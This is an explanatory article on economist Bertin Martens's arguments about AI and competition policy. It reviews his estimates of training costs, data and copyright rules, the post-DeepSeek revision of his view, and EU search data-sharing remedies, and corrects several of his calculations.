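# Bertin Martens on why AI challenges competition policy

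## Who is Bertin Martens, and what does he argue about AI and competition?

Bertin Martens is an economist at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, where he studies data markets, online platforms and artificial intelligence. In papers published since 2023, he has examined what competition policy, the body of law that stops firms from shutting out rivals or buying up too much of a market, can do about AI. He argues that it can do rather little about the most capable models. Only a few very large technology companies can pay the high cost of building them, start-ups need those companies as partners, and the usual legal remedies do not lower the cost.

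### Career and employer

Martens was deputy chief economist for trade at the European Commission, the EU's executive, according to his Bruegel profile page, *Bertin Martens*. He then led digital economy research at the Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville, where he worked for more than a decade, until April 2022. He is also a non-resident fellow at the Tilburg Law and Economics Center in the Netherlands.

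His page on RePEc, an index of economics papers, is titled *Bertin Martens* and lists work going back to studies of irrigation schemes in the 1980s, including a co-written book on the economics of foreign aid. At the Joint Research Centre he wrote about online shops that turn away customers from other EU countries, access to car data, and pooling health records. In 2018, well before ChatGPT, he published a paper on how rules for data access affect machine learning.

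Bruegel is a think tank founded in 2005. States supply 30.9 percent of its funding, companies 30.3 percent, and institutions such as central banks 8.6 percent, and the rest comes from revenue outside the membership programme (Bruegel, 2025). The 48 corporate members in May 2025 included Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, the six firms whose power Martens writes about. Each corporate member pays €50,000 a year, according to Bruegel's *Transparency* page, so the six contribute about €300,000, or just under 4 percent of Bruegel's income. Members elect the board and have a say in the research agenda, but Bruegel leaves conclusions to its authors and takes no institutional view. The six firms have an obvious interest in the finding that regulators can do little about them, though the funding figures don't show that they influenced it.

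### From chips to users

An AI service reaches the public through a chain of markets. The chain starts with the makers of specialised processors. Nvidia leads this market, and its challengers are AMD, Intel and the large technology firms that design their own chips. The chip makers depend on suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Cloud computing companies install these chips by the hundred thousand in data centres and rent out the capacity. The other main input is data, such as books, web pages, pictures and sound.

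Developers such as OpenAI combine computing power and data into a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, on which other firms can build many applications. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Several stages of work lie behind each answer that a user sees:

- *Pre-training* is the first and traditionally the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for example a large part of the public web.
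- *Fine-tuning* is later training on smaller, chosen data. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts.
- *Distillation* means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", for instance to get a model that runs on a phone.
- *Inference* is the running of the finished model to answer users. Its cost grows with use: a million questions cost more than a thousand.

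Further down the chain, firms that Martens calls deployers put models into products. Microsoft, for example, builds them into its office software and its Bing search engine. OpenAI also runs a store that held 159,000 specialised versions of ChatGPT by the end of April 2024.

A firm that owns several successive stages is *vertically integrated*. In Bruegel's *Do AI markets create competition policy concerns?* (2020), the economist J. Anderson gave the example of Google, which trained its own algorithms on its own data, with its own chips in its own cloud. Martens groups Google with Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia under the label *GAMMANs*.

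Larger companies have an advantage in this chain for several reasons. *Economies of scale* mean that average cost falls as output grows. A $100 million training run costs $100 per user for a service with a million users, and $1 per user for a service with 100 million. *Economies of scope* arise when doing several things together is cheaper or more valuable than doing them separately, as when a company uses one set of search records to rank web pages, sell advertising and improve a chatbot. *Network effects* make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. An app store with many users attracts developers, whose apps attract more users.

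Martens also relies on the difference between *rival* and *non-rival* inputs. A chip is rival because no one else can use it while it works on one company's model. A dataset is non-rival because every developer can train on the same copy of Wikipedia at once. Scarce chips therefore have to be divided among developers, while limits on access to data need some other justification.

### The EU's tools, and the fear of acting too late again

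EU law gives the authorities three main instruments. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal, so an authority has to show that a firm both has market power and has misused it. Anderson gave two examples of possible abuse in AI. A firm that dominates model training could sell that service only to customers who also buy its data storage, or the sole owner of labelled X-ray images could refuse to sell them to a rival maker of diagnostic software.

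Courts have also used Article 102 to give rivals access to an *essential facility*, which is an asset they need, cannot feasibly duplicate and have no reasonable alternative to. A standard example is the only suitable port on a coast, owned by a ferry company.

Merger control lets authorities examine acquisitions and block harmful ones, but only when there is a merger. When Microsoft hired much of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in early 2024, critics saw this as a way to get a company's talent without buying the company.

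The *Digital Markets Act* (DMA), a 2022 EU law, sets rules of conduct in advance for *gatekeepers*, firms that the Commission designates because businesses cannot easily avoid their platforms. The rules cover listed *core platform services*, such as search engines and operating systems, including Google's Android. By July 2024 every GAMMAN except Nvidia was a gatekeeper. The Bruegel working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) describes a measure, which the Commission published in draft in April 2026, that would require Google to give rival AI assistants access to the Android phone functions they need. Rules of this kind often involve *unbundling*, the separation of products or technical layers so that users or rivals can replace one without the others. For example, a phone is unbundled if its owner can remove the built-in assistant and install another.

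The DMA grew out of a failure in the 2010s, when a few online platforms became dominant before traditional investigations, which can take years, could catch up. When ChatGPT set off a new boom, authorities did not want to be "caught short a second time", as Martens put it in his main paper on the subject, Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024). By summer 2024, France, Portugal, Hungary, the United Kingdom and the United States had all opened inquiries into deals between large technology firms and AI start-ups, and the US Department of Justice had called its own scrutiny "urgent". Authorities have continued to examine AI markets early. The French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), for example, followed its opinions on cloud computing and generative AI with *AI agents*, an opinion on software that acts on a user's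 behalf.

### The argument of July 2024

Martens begins with the large number of AI models on the market. A Stanford University survey listed more than 500 notable models, and about two thirds of foundation models were open and free for anyone to use. But developers kept most of the best models closed. An application built on a weaker model will itself be weaker, so the number of available models is a poor measure of competition among the best ones.

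Martens argues that the cost of pre-training keeps firms from reaching the frontier of AI. A developer pays this cost before it has any customers, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Martens saw this fixed cost rising exponentially, with no sign yet of diminishing returns to larger inputs. If the trend continued, start-ups and governments would be unable to afford frontier models, and eventually even a GAMMAN company might be unable to pay for one alone.

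Start-ups that want to stay at the frontier must therefore make deals with large firms. Martens calls these deals *co-opetition agreements*, in which firms cooperate on some activities while competing on others. A start-up gives a large firm access to its newest model in exchange for computing power and perhaps a route to customers, while its model competes with the large firm's own. Amazon's deal with the AI developer Anthropic is an example. Authorities are suspicious of such deals, but Martens thinks that start-ups at the frontier cannot do without them, and he noted that several investigations had found no "smoking guns".

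Chips and data are further bottlenecks, and he treats them differently because one is rival and the other is not. For chips he looks for a fair way of sharing out a limited supply and fails to find one:

- Under first come, first served, one buyer could take the whole output and resell it.
- Quotas would need some agreed basis for deciding who deserves how much.
- The essential facilities doctrine does not apply, because there is more than one source of hardware.
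- Public supercomputers would be too small, and politicians would still have to choose who may use them.

He also dismisses auctions, saying only that they are "hard to conceive". This is a weak argument, since cloud companies already ration computing time by price. He doesn't mention the more natural objection, that the richest bidders would win. Data doesn't have the same physical problem, because everyone could share it. The obstacles to sharing it are legal, especially copyright.

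Authorities could still police the terms of partnerships, or apply the DMA to AI services that gatekeepers build into their products. Martens accepts the aim of open markets but doubts the means, because real openness would require regulators to separate models and services that engineers designed to work together, which might do consumers "more harm than good".

Martens concludes that if training costs keep growing exponentially, competition policy for AI may need to be revised to put collaboration ahead of competition, eventually even among the GAMMANs themselves. Computing infrastructure and data might then become an essential facility, with agreed rules for shared access. This fits his earlier rejection of the doctrine only if the several sources of hardware effectively shrink to one, for instance because the giants pool their resources. Allowing such collaboration would also reverse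 normal practice, since competition authorities usually try to prevent cooperation between the largest rivals in a market. Martens does not say who would write the access rules or set the price. In a talk that December, which Markus' Academy's *The Incongruent Economics of AI* summarises, he asked how regulators can permit such collaboration and treat AI as a global natural monopoly (a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several) while preserving competition between models.

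So the brief contains many more limits than solutions. It recommends that the EU keep markets for AI inputs and services open "as far as technically possible and economically meaningful". Its other two recommendations fall outside competition policy: holding down the cost of complying with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and loosening copyright rules for training data.

Martens's pessimism applies only to the frontier. Below it, he expects intense competition and sees less need for authorities to intervene. A start-up can fine-tune a smaller model for one task, or connect an existing model to a client's own documents, without a large company's budget. He also acknowledged that a new generation of models might have a different cost structure, and in 2025 he revised his view of costs after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheaper models.

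### Papers since 2023

These are his main publications on AI, data and competition, in order of appearance as far as the catalogues of RePEc and Bruegel show it:

- 2023: *Pro- and anti-competitive provisions in the proposed European Union Data Act*, on an EU law about access to data.
- 2023: *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?*, on whether chatbots could do more than forced data sharing to bring competition to search.
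- 2023: *Are new EU data market regulations coherent and efficient?*, on how the EU's data laws fit together.
- 2024: *Economic arguments in favour of reducing copyright protection*, a working paper on the material that generative AI learns from and the works it produces.
- May 2024: *The impact of search engine data sharing on competition and consumer welfare*, a journal article.
- 18 July 2024: the policy brief on AI and competition policy.
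- October 2024: *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, on whether the gains from AI can pay for it.
- October 2024: *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, on strategy for the EU.
- 2025: *Using data as a production factor*, with proposals for EU data policy.
- 2025: *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, the brief with his revised view of costs.
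- 10 September 2025: *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind*.
- 2 December 2025: *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising*.
- 8 December 2025: *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, on the Commission's plan to simplify its digital laws.
- 27 August 2026: a working paper on consent banners under the EU's data protection law, the subject of Eunews' *GDPR data consent is "fiction", according to a Bruegel study* (2026).

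## Are the costs of building AI models a barrier that competition policy cannot remove?

Martens's pessimism starts from the cost of training a model, which rules on how companies behave cannot lower. How justified this pessimism is depends on how fast that cost is rising.

Martens relies on figures from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when it was released, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They counted energy and the value that the chips lost during the run, not the full price of the chips. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A start-up can avoid the larger bill by renting chips for a few months, but only if another company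 has bought them.

### The extrapolation to 2030

In his October 2024 working paper on AI investment, Martens estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $120 million in 2023 and cites cost growth of 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. He projects that one model will cost $60 billion by 2030, close to the $55 billion implied by the lower growth rate ($120 million × 2.4⁷). His figure for 2035 is nearly $6 trillion, which he finds implausible.

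Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. Cottier and colleagues gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for the yearly growth factor, and their estimate of $40 million for GPT-4 is a third of Martens's starting point.

| Cost in 2023 | Growth per year | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 2.4-fold | $1.7 billion | $55 billion |
| $120 million | 2.0-fold | $1.0 billion | $15 billion |
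| $120 million | 2.9-fold | $2.9 billion | $207 billion |
| $40 million | 2.4-fold | $0.6 billion | $18 billion |

Developers publish little about their costs, so the figure for 2026 can only be compared with other forecasts. Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who in April 2024 expected training runs to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years. Martens's projection lies between the two. Even the lowest forecast would exclude most firms, so cost would remain a barrier even if his extrapolation were much too high.

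Martens's figures for infrastructure are less reliable. He starts with the $800 million of infrastructure for GPT-4, projects that this will rise to $500 billion by 2030, and assumes that five firms will each spend that much, for a total of $2.5 trillion. That is less than 2 percent of the $143 trillion he expects world GDP to reach in 2030, not 7 percent as he says. The total is 7 percent of the $36 trillion he expects the world to invest that year.

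Large firms may well reach such a sum. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to the OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. If that spending then grew by 40 percent a year, it would reach $2.5 trillion in 2030. Not all of this money goes to AI, but spending on this scale gives little support to Martens's suggestion that the largest firms may have to pool their computing power. That suggestion was also his reason for thinking that computing power could become a shared essential facility.

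Martens also overstates how quickly hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose 0.14 *orders of magnitude* of value a year, which means they keep 10^−0.14, or about 72 percent, of their value after one year. Martens reads the rate as 140 percent a year, which would make chips worthless after eight and a half months.

Finally, Martens asks how much growth would be needed to recoup the investment in AI. In his example, digital firms invest $1 trillion and productivity then rises by 3 percent in the other 90 percent of the economy, which adds 2.7 percent to GDP. If the investors capture half of the gain, they need an economy of about $74 trillion to break even, roughly the combined GDP of the advanced economies. This calculation understates the return by counting only one year of extra output, since productivity gains usually last. But it also overstates the return by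 attributing the whole 3 percent to AI, even though Martens puts current productivity growth at about 1.5 percent.

### Why a straight line can hide diminishing returns

The extrapolation rests on a claim about returns. In July 2024 Martens saw no sign that they were diminishing, and in October he wrote of "constant returns to scale", which to an economist means that a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output. His evidence, in the July brief for Bruegel, was a chart with logarithmic axes on which AI models lie along a straight line. But the chart plots computing power against training cost. Both measure inputs, so the chart does not show how much better the models became.

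His other evidence does concern performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and recorded their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they chose the size of the model well and had enough data, the loss L fell with computing power C along a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

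Here C₀ is a constant. Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of what remains. A developer would need 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a million times as much, to halve the loss.

The power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes because each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by the same percentage. The returns still diminish from the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the power law as a local description of experiments in which large increases in computing bring only modest reductions in loss.

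Martens may have based his reading on how Kaplan and colleagues used the term "diminishing returns". They used it only for cases where a developer enlarges the model or the dataset but not both, so that performance falls behind the power law.

The correction partly supports his argument and partly weakens it. Diminishing returns explain why each new generation of models costs a multiple of the last, and so why few firms can lead. But they also help followers, because by this formula a firm with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have a loss only about 12 percent higher. Customers may still care about that difference, since a model with slightly higher loss could fail at a task that the leader's model finishes.

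### Public computing and Europe's place below the frontier

Martens concluded from the cost trend that frontier computing was "completely out of reach of public funding". His October 2024 policy brief on EU strategy compared EuroHPC, the EU's network of nine public supercomputers, with a Meta computing centre. EuroHPC had a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and at most a few thousand of the Nvidia processors used for AI. The Meta centre reportedly had 600,000 of them, worth $18 billion at $30,000 each. Equipping nine such centres with new chips every year would cost $162 billion a year.

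Both steps overstate the cost. Europe would not need nine copies of Meta's most advanced centre to train a frontier model. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues actually used, $162 billion of chips would lose about $45 billion in value in the first year. The chips for one centre would cost less than a fifth of the €100 billion that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, proposed for AI infrastructure in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced €200 billion of public and private AI investment, though Martens found the announcement lacking in detail.

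Martens's practical objections are better than his arithmetic. The rules that opened EuroHPC to companies do not specify who gets scarce computing time, at what price, or whether a start-up that trains a model on a public machine may keep using it to serve customers. Even with free chips, a European start-up would still have to find those customers, whereas Microsoft can put a new model into office software that millions of people already pay for.

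Martens therefore advises Europe to "prosper below the tech frontier". European firms would serve particular industries by building smaller, specialised models, or applications on top of other companies' models. He expects most productivity growth to come from such uses, because businesses take years to absorb a new technology. He thinks this market needs no subsidy, since developers were already releasing more than a dozen derived models an hour in 2024. He would rather the EU deepened its venture capital market. In the first half of that year, the EU attracted only 6 percent of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide.

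Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* gives similar advice, based on an argument about prices. If competing models become cheap and interchangeable, their makers will not capture much of the value, and Europe would do better as a fast and sophisticated user.

The main argument for building frontier AI anyway is that it would reduce dependence on other countries. The OECD warns that countries with little AI capacity of their own could face higher prices, interrupted services, export controls or selective access to the best models. *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid*, a policy brief from IEP@BU at Bocconi University in Milan, also considers the risk of leaving frontier AI in the hands of "a few private citizens". But it argues that Europe's best chance lies in a different kind of AI that needs less data.

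Martens writes that a separate European frontier industry would need a subsidy, which would be the price of geopolitical independence. That is a fair description, but it means competition economics cannot settle whether to pay the subsidy. Governments pay for armies without expecting a commercial return, and they can use an estimate of training costs only to work out what independence would cost.

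### The revision after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed to have built it for a fraction of the usual cost, and share prices of American technology companies fell sharply. Two months later Martens revised his account, writing that returns to pre-training had been diminishing since mid-2024, partly because developers were running out of human-written text. His first brief had found no sign of diminishing returns in mid-2024.

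DeepSeek began with V3, a general model that it had divided into specialised sub-models to save memory and computing. It then used V3 and other companies' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and probably OpenAI's o1, to produce 800,000 example questions with reasoning and answers. It fine-tuned R1 on these examples, and fine-tuning takes much less computing than pre-training. Another group soon fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples in seven hours.

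Martens concluded from this that the cost structure of AI had changed. Developers' fixed costs are lower because they can improve a model through fine-tuning, and distillation lets a follower learn from a model that someone else paid to train. Inference costs more per question when a model reasons for longer. Cheaper models also attract more use, so he still expected total demand for computing power to grow.

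He also reported a more sceptical view from Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and whose company competes with DeepSeek. Amodei estimated that training costs had fallen eightfold but rated DeepSeek's performance at half that of the best models. That made the net gain about fourfold, in line with the existing trend of improvement. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, the increase would cancel a fourfold saving in about 19 months.

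The famous low price also covered only the fine-tuning of R1, not the pre-training of the models it learned from. DeepSeek said it had 2,500 high-end Nvidia chips, while Amodei estimated about 50,000 chips of mixed quality. Martens largely accepts these points. He sees a new scaling cycle starting in fine-tuning, and he still thinks large models are necessary as teacher models.

The revision shifts the difficulty from financing a model to recovering its cost. When rival models are about equally good, competition pushes the price towards the cost of inference and leaves nothing to cover training. Distillation makes this worse because the owner of the teacher model bears the training cost, and the owner of the student model can then charge less.

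In Martens's account, policymakers face a dilemma over whether to protect AI developers from copying. Protection preserves the profits that reward investment but slows the spread of knowledge. Tolerating copying makes services cheaper and innovation faster, until too few firms find it worthwhile to train an original model. The terms of use of most large models forbid customers from using them to build competing products. Martens doubts that developers can easily enforce this, though they could watch for suspicious patterns of questions or charge more for long extractions.

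Copying also has a technical limit. Martens cites research in which an overly capable teacher model produced a worse student model, so a small developer cannot simply distil the strongest model available. On balance, he favours weaker protection than before because AI makes innovation cheaper, but he does not say how much weaker.

The dilemma Martens describes implies that policy has more influence over costs than he acknowledged in 2024. Legislators and courts can decide whether a ban on distillation is enforceable, and their decision will affect how much a follower must spend. But someone must still train the original model, so they would be deciding how to share its cost.

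### Will rising costs leave only one or two firms?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start from the same high fixed costs as Martens but leave the outcome more open. In September 2023 they had described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced better models than the original GPT-4. The top models had become close substitutes. In blind comparisons, users would prefer the first-ranked model to the fourth only about 58 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had reached the top three within 17 months, which suggests that a newcomer with a very rich backer can enter at the frontier.

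Korinek and Vipra still see a force towards natural monopoly. Suppose all developers together earn $10 billion a year above their running costs. That would pay for ten models at $1 billion each, but only two at $5 billion. A growing market could pay for more models, but they do not claim to know whether revenue or training costs will rise faster. Early online platforms also went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before a few survivors took over.

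Korinek and Vipra identify another advantage for leaders that has little to do with the price of chips. A laboratory with a better internal model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one, so its lead may keep growing if further progress does not become too difficult. To counter this, they suggest mandatory disclosure of research results, early access for outsiders to the leading tools, and support for open-source development, subject to safety concerns. These measures would not make chips cheaper, but they could save followers the cost of rediscovering what the leader already knows. Martens's brief of July 2024 gives this possibility little attention.

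Meyers and Bourreau (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, they find that barriers to entry are falling and that economies of scale in AI matter less as costs shift from training models to answering each query. Developers can rent computing power when they need it or adapt an open model, and specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave have grown alongside the largest providers.

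Meyers and Bourreau cite Martens's DeepSeek brief for the shift in costs, so their finding is not independent support for his revision. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though CERRE states that the companies are not responsible for its contents. Meyers and Bourreau also qualify their optimism, noting that few if any AI developers make a profit. Some may leave the market or merge into larger firms, while others may become profitable or find new sources of income such as advertising. They also think that, while the market stays dynamic, a developer's ban on distillation would be hard to challenge as anti-competitive if the developer needs it to justify its investment.

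### The market in 2026

Prices have kept falling and new developers have kept entering the market since then. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The OECD also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", the models that offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stays there for only a few months.

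These eight do not all compete at the highest quality, because a cheap model of middling quality can also be the best at its price. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and attributes this to high entry costs. Almost all the leading models come from the United States or China. Cheaper output does not always mean a smaller bill, because AI agents use far more computing per task than simple chatbots.

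The OECD's index measures the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. Its fall fits Martens's account of squeezed margins, in which a developer has little time to recover its training costs before others offer better value.

Free models add to the pressure on prices. The OECD finds that open-source development has lowered the cost of entry and reduced dependence on a few providers. The scores that Korinek and Vipra reported for November 2024 imply that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 only about 60 percent of the time. Customers who could accept slightly weaker answers therefore had an alternative to the leading models, which limited what the leading providers could charge.

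However, Llama came from a large firm. Meta is one of Martens's GAMMANs, and giving the model away did not hurt its main business, advertising.

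## Does control of data protect large firms from competitors?

A developer that can afford chips still needs data to train on. Martens regards most limits on the use of data as wasteful because data, unlike chips, is non-rival, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for others.

### Why data can be worth more to society than to its owner

Data also brings economies of scope, because researchers can often learn more from combined datasets than from each one separately. A hospital with 40 rare-disease patients may be unable to tell a drug's side effect from chance, but 25 such hospitals pooling data on 1,000 patients would be much more likely to succeed. Martens's own example is the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme that pools health data for research. In his December 2024 talk, summarised by Markus' Academy, he concluded that the social value of data exceeds its private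 value. Exclusive rights under copyright or privacy law then cause a market failure by preventing useful sharing.

Suppose a publisher owns a news archive that costs nothing to copy. Training on it is worth €10 million to a large developer, €4 million to a medium-sized one and €1 million to a start-up, so society gains €15 million if all three use it. If the publisher has to charge every developer the same price, it earns most by charging €10 million and selling only to the large developer. A price of €4 million would bring in €8 million, and a price of €1 million only €3 million. The two smaller developers go without the archive, which loses society €5 million of value and gives the large firm an advantage over them.

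This example assumes the archive already exists. If licence income pays for next year's reporting, free access today could leave less news to train on later. The waste also arises because the publisher charges every developer the same high price. If it could charge each developer what the archive was worth to that developer, it would serve all three. Non-rivalry is therefore a stronger argument for wide access than for free access.

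### Training data and the opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner opts out. As ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) explains, the AI Act built on this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The requirement also covers models trained outside the EU but offered there. Martens said in his talk that the share of owners opting out had risen from 25 to 40 percent in a year.

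In his July 2024 brief for Bruegel, Martens argued that licensing would further reduce the short supply of training text. Developers had reached the limits of high-quality human-edited text, and training on machine-written text could make a model's quality collapse. Large firms could pay for licences that many start-ups could not afford. Small language communities would also suffer more because they have less text to begin with. Losing 40 percent of the available text would still leave developers plenty in English, but might leave too little in Estonian. He therefore proposed removing the opt-out from Article 4.

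Martens listed OpenAI deals with the New York Times, Bertelsmann and Reddit to show that large firms can buy access to data. Including the New York Times is almost certainly a mistake, because the newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and the case was still ongoing when the brief appeared. His point still holds, since OpenAI did sign deals with other publishers, but the list leaves out the owners who sued instead of selling.

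Rightsholders argue that they deserve payment when others build products on their work. A draft European Parliament text, which the European Alliance for Research Excellence (2025) quotes, described unpaid training as a "systemic imbalance" that undermines the creative sector. It added that owners cannot easily opt out in practice. Martens replies, in Bruegel's *Why should EU copyright protection be reduced to realise the innovation benefits*, that training does not reduce media sales to consumers. A licence fee would then be a windfall, and the parties would have no objective benchmark for setting it.

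His later work makes that reply harder to defend. In December 2025 Martens wrote that AI answers draw users away from original content and from the advertising that pays for it. He could respond that training a model is separate from using it to answer questions, since a publisher loses a visit when a chatbot summarises today's article, whether or not the model trained on the newspaper's archive. But the two are not entirely separate, because a model has to learn from a great deal of writing before it can replace any of it.

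### Collective licensing and levies

The French competition authority proposed collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses the works of many owners, with prices that vary with the value of the data. In 2024 Martens wrote only that it was unclear how this would work, but he gave his reasons in Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025). The licensing organisation would still have to track which works each model uses and decide what they are worth. For many small web publishers, the cost of arranging payment could exceed the payment. National organisations would also set their own rules and prices, which would fragment the EU market. Spain had already proposed a scheme and dropped it.

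These problems are mostly about how to divide the money, and they need not block access to the data. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) accepts much of Martens's diagnosis, since individual licences mainly connect the largest developers with the largest rightsholders, but it proposes a collective payment tied to training. CEPA's *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI* also prefers a legal right to payment over the opt-out, because developers would not have to negotiate with every owner.

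In the archive example, a levy on each developer's revenue would let all three developers train and would still pay the publisher. Martens is right that no market price exists to guide the rate. But many European countries already set similar levies on blank discs and copying devices to compensate artists for private copies. Mistral, the French AI developer, has called for a European content levy, according to Open Future. So at least one European developer thinks it could operate under a levy, although Mistral is much better funded than most start-ups.

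### EU copyright rules in 2026

By September 2025 Martens thought the Commission had found a way to soften the law without changing it. Under its guidelines for reporting training data, which accompany a voluntary code of practice, AI developers need only provide a summary list of the most relevant web domains. Most large developers signed the code, though Meta and xAI did not sign its copyright provisions. Martens called this "muddling through" and warned that leaving out small publishers could bias models against smaller languages.

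He also replaced his proposal to delete the opt-out with a wider reading of the Article 4 exception, which would let models learn from all legally accessible content, including pages they retrieve after training. Copyright would then apply only to outputs that come too close to an original. He compared this to patents, which anyone may read and learn from. The comparison is imperfect, because a patent also stops competitors from using the invention, even if they copy none of the text.

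Martens expected retrieval to matter more over time and training data to matter less, as developers relied more on synthetic data. The first AI copyright case before the EU's Court of Justice reflects that shift. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over chatbot answers that drew on its news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the articles. He still takes the provisional view that the Article 4 exception generally covers training. On retrieval, the issue actually in dispute, he concludes that a chatbot's use of press articles may infringe publishers' rights. The opinion does not bind the Court. If the judges follow it, Martens will get much of what he wants for training, but not the free retrieval he proposed in 2025.

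Legislators may still change the rules. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted for what Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) calls a permanent fix. The Commission then ran a consultation on copyright and AI until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission wants to improve pay for creators and make it easier for AI developers to use their work. Open Future sees these aims as conflicting.

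Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the opt-out as a compromise, provided that owners can express it in a standard, machine-readable form. Biga accepts that this gives up some economic growth. Meta, one of the GAMMANs, funded the study, yet it stops short of Martens's original proposal.

### User data in search engines and chatbots

Large firms also hold records of what their users do, which no rival can collect from the public web. When a user skips the first two search results and clicks on the third, the search engine can learn to rank that page higher. Better results attract more users, who generate more data. Prufer and Schottmüller modelled two firms competing in such a market and found that the market tips towards monopoly under very mild conditions. Once it has tipped, neither the leader nor the challenger has much incentive to innovate.

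Martens accepted this account of search in his 2023 paper, *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?*, but doubted the EU's remedy. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper's search engine to share data with smaller ones, which have no duty to share data in return. He warned that this could split user data among competitors and reduce the quality of search, especially for rare queries.

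If Google handled 90 of every 100 searches and shared its data with two rivals that handled 5 each, the rivals might grow to 15 each while Google fell to 70. Each rival could then learn from 85 searches, its own 15 plus Google's 70. Google could learn from only 70, down from 90, so its users, who would still make most of the searches, might get slightly worse results. Under the symmetric sharing that Martens proposed, all three would learn from all 100. However, the dominant firm would then get its rivals' data, and a search engine that attracts users by promising privacy would have to give their queries to Google.

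He also proposed letting users transfer their search history and profile to another search engine in real time. That could help a new engine personalise results for people who switch, but it would help less with rare queries, where an engine needs to learn from many people.

Martens was more hopeful about chatbots. Pre-training requires no user data, so a newcomer does not need millions of users to build a good chatbot. He thought a competitive chatbot market could, under certain conditions, crowd out Google's search monopoly and make compulsory data sharing unnecessary.

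He has since qualified this. In the December 2024 talk he noted that developers were using proprietary and live data, such as social media posts, to improve models after training. If users' activity makes a model better, AI could develop the same winner-takes-all dynamics as search. A year later he still held that AI models have no network effects, but wrote that harvesting user data and drawing on search data could create them. The economist Catherine Tucker is more sceptical. She notes in a set of slides that most uses of AI suffer from congestion, because additional users slow the service down instead of improving it.

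Much of the disagreement depends on which part of a chatbot people mean. To answer questions about current events, a chatbot combines a language model with a search system that finds web pages. The search system may have network effects even if the model has none. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that the Commission relies on this distinction. The Commission argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative models, but that Google's chatbots are better at finding web content because of data from Google Search.

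Google also has an advantage in collecting web pages. Nearly all websites allow its crawler, the program that copies pages for its index, because they need to appear in Google's search results. Many large sites block other crawlers.

Negreiro (2025), in *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless reports that many people now use chatbots as search engines and that this has intensified competition. Google still had about 90 percent of the global search-engine market in February 2026, and Bing about 5 percent. Those shares can stay the same while people ask chatbots more of their questions, so they are a poor test of Martens's 2023 prediction.

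### The order to share Google's search data

Google began offering search data to rivals in March 2024, just before its DMA duties took effect. Only one company bought any, and it bought a small sample. So Martens was right when he wrote in December 2025 that data-sharing remedies had produced no tangible results.

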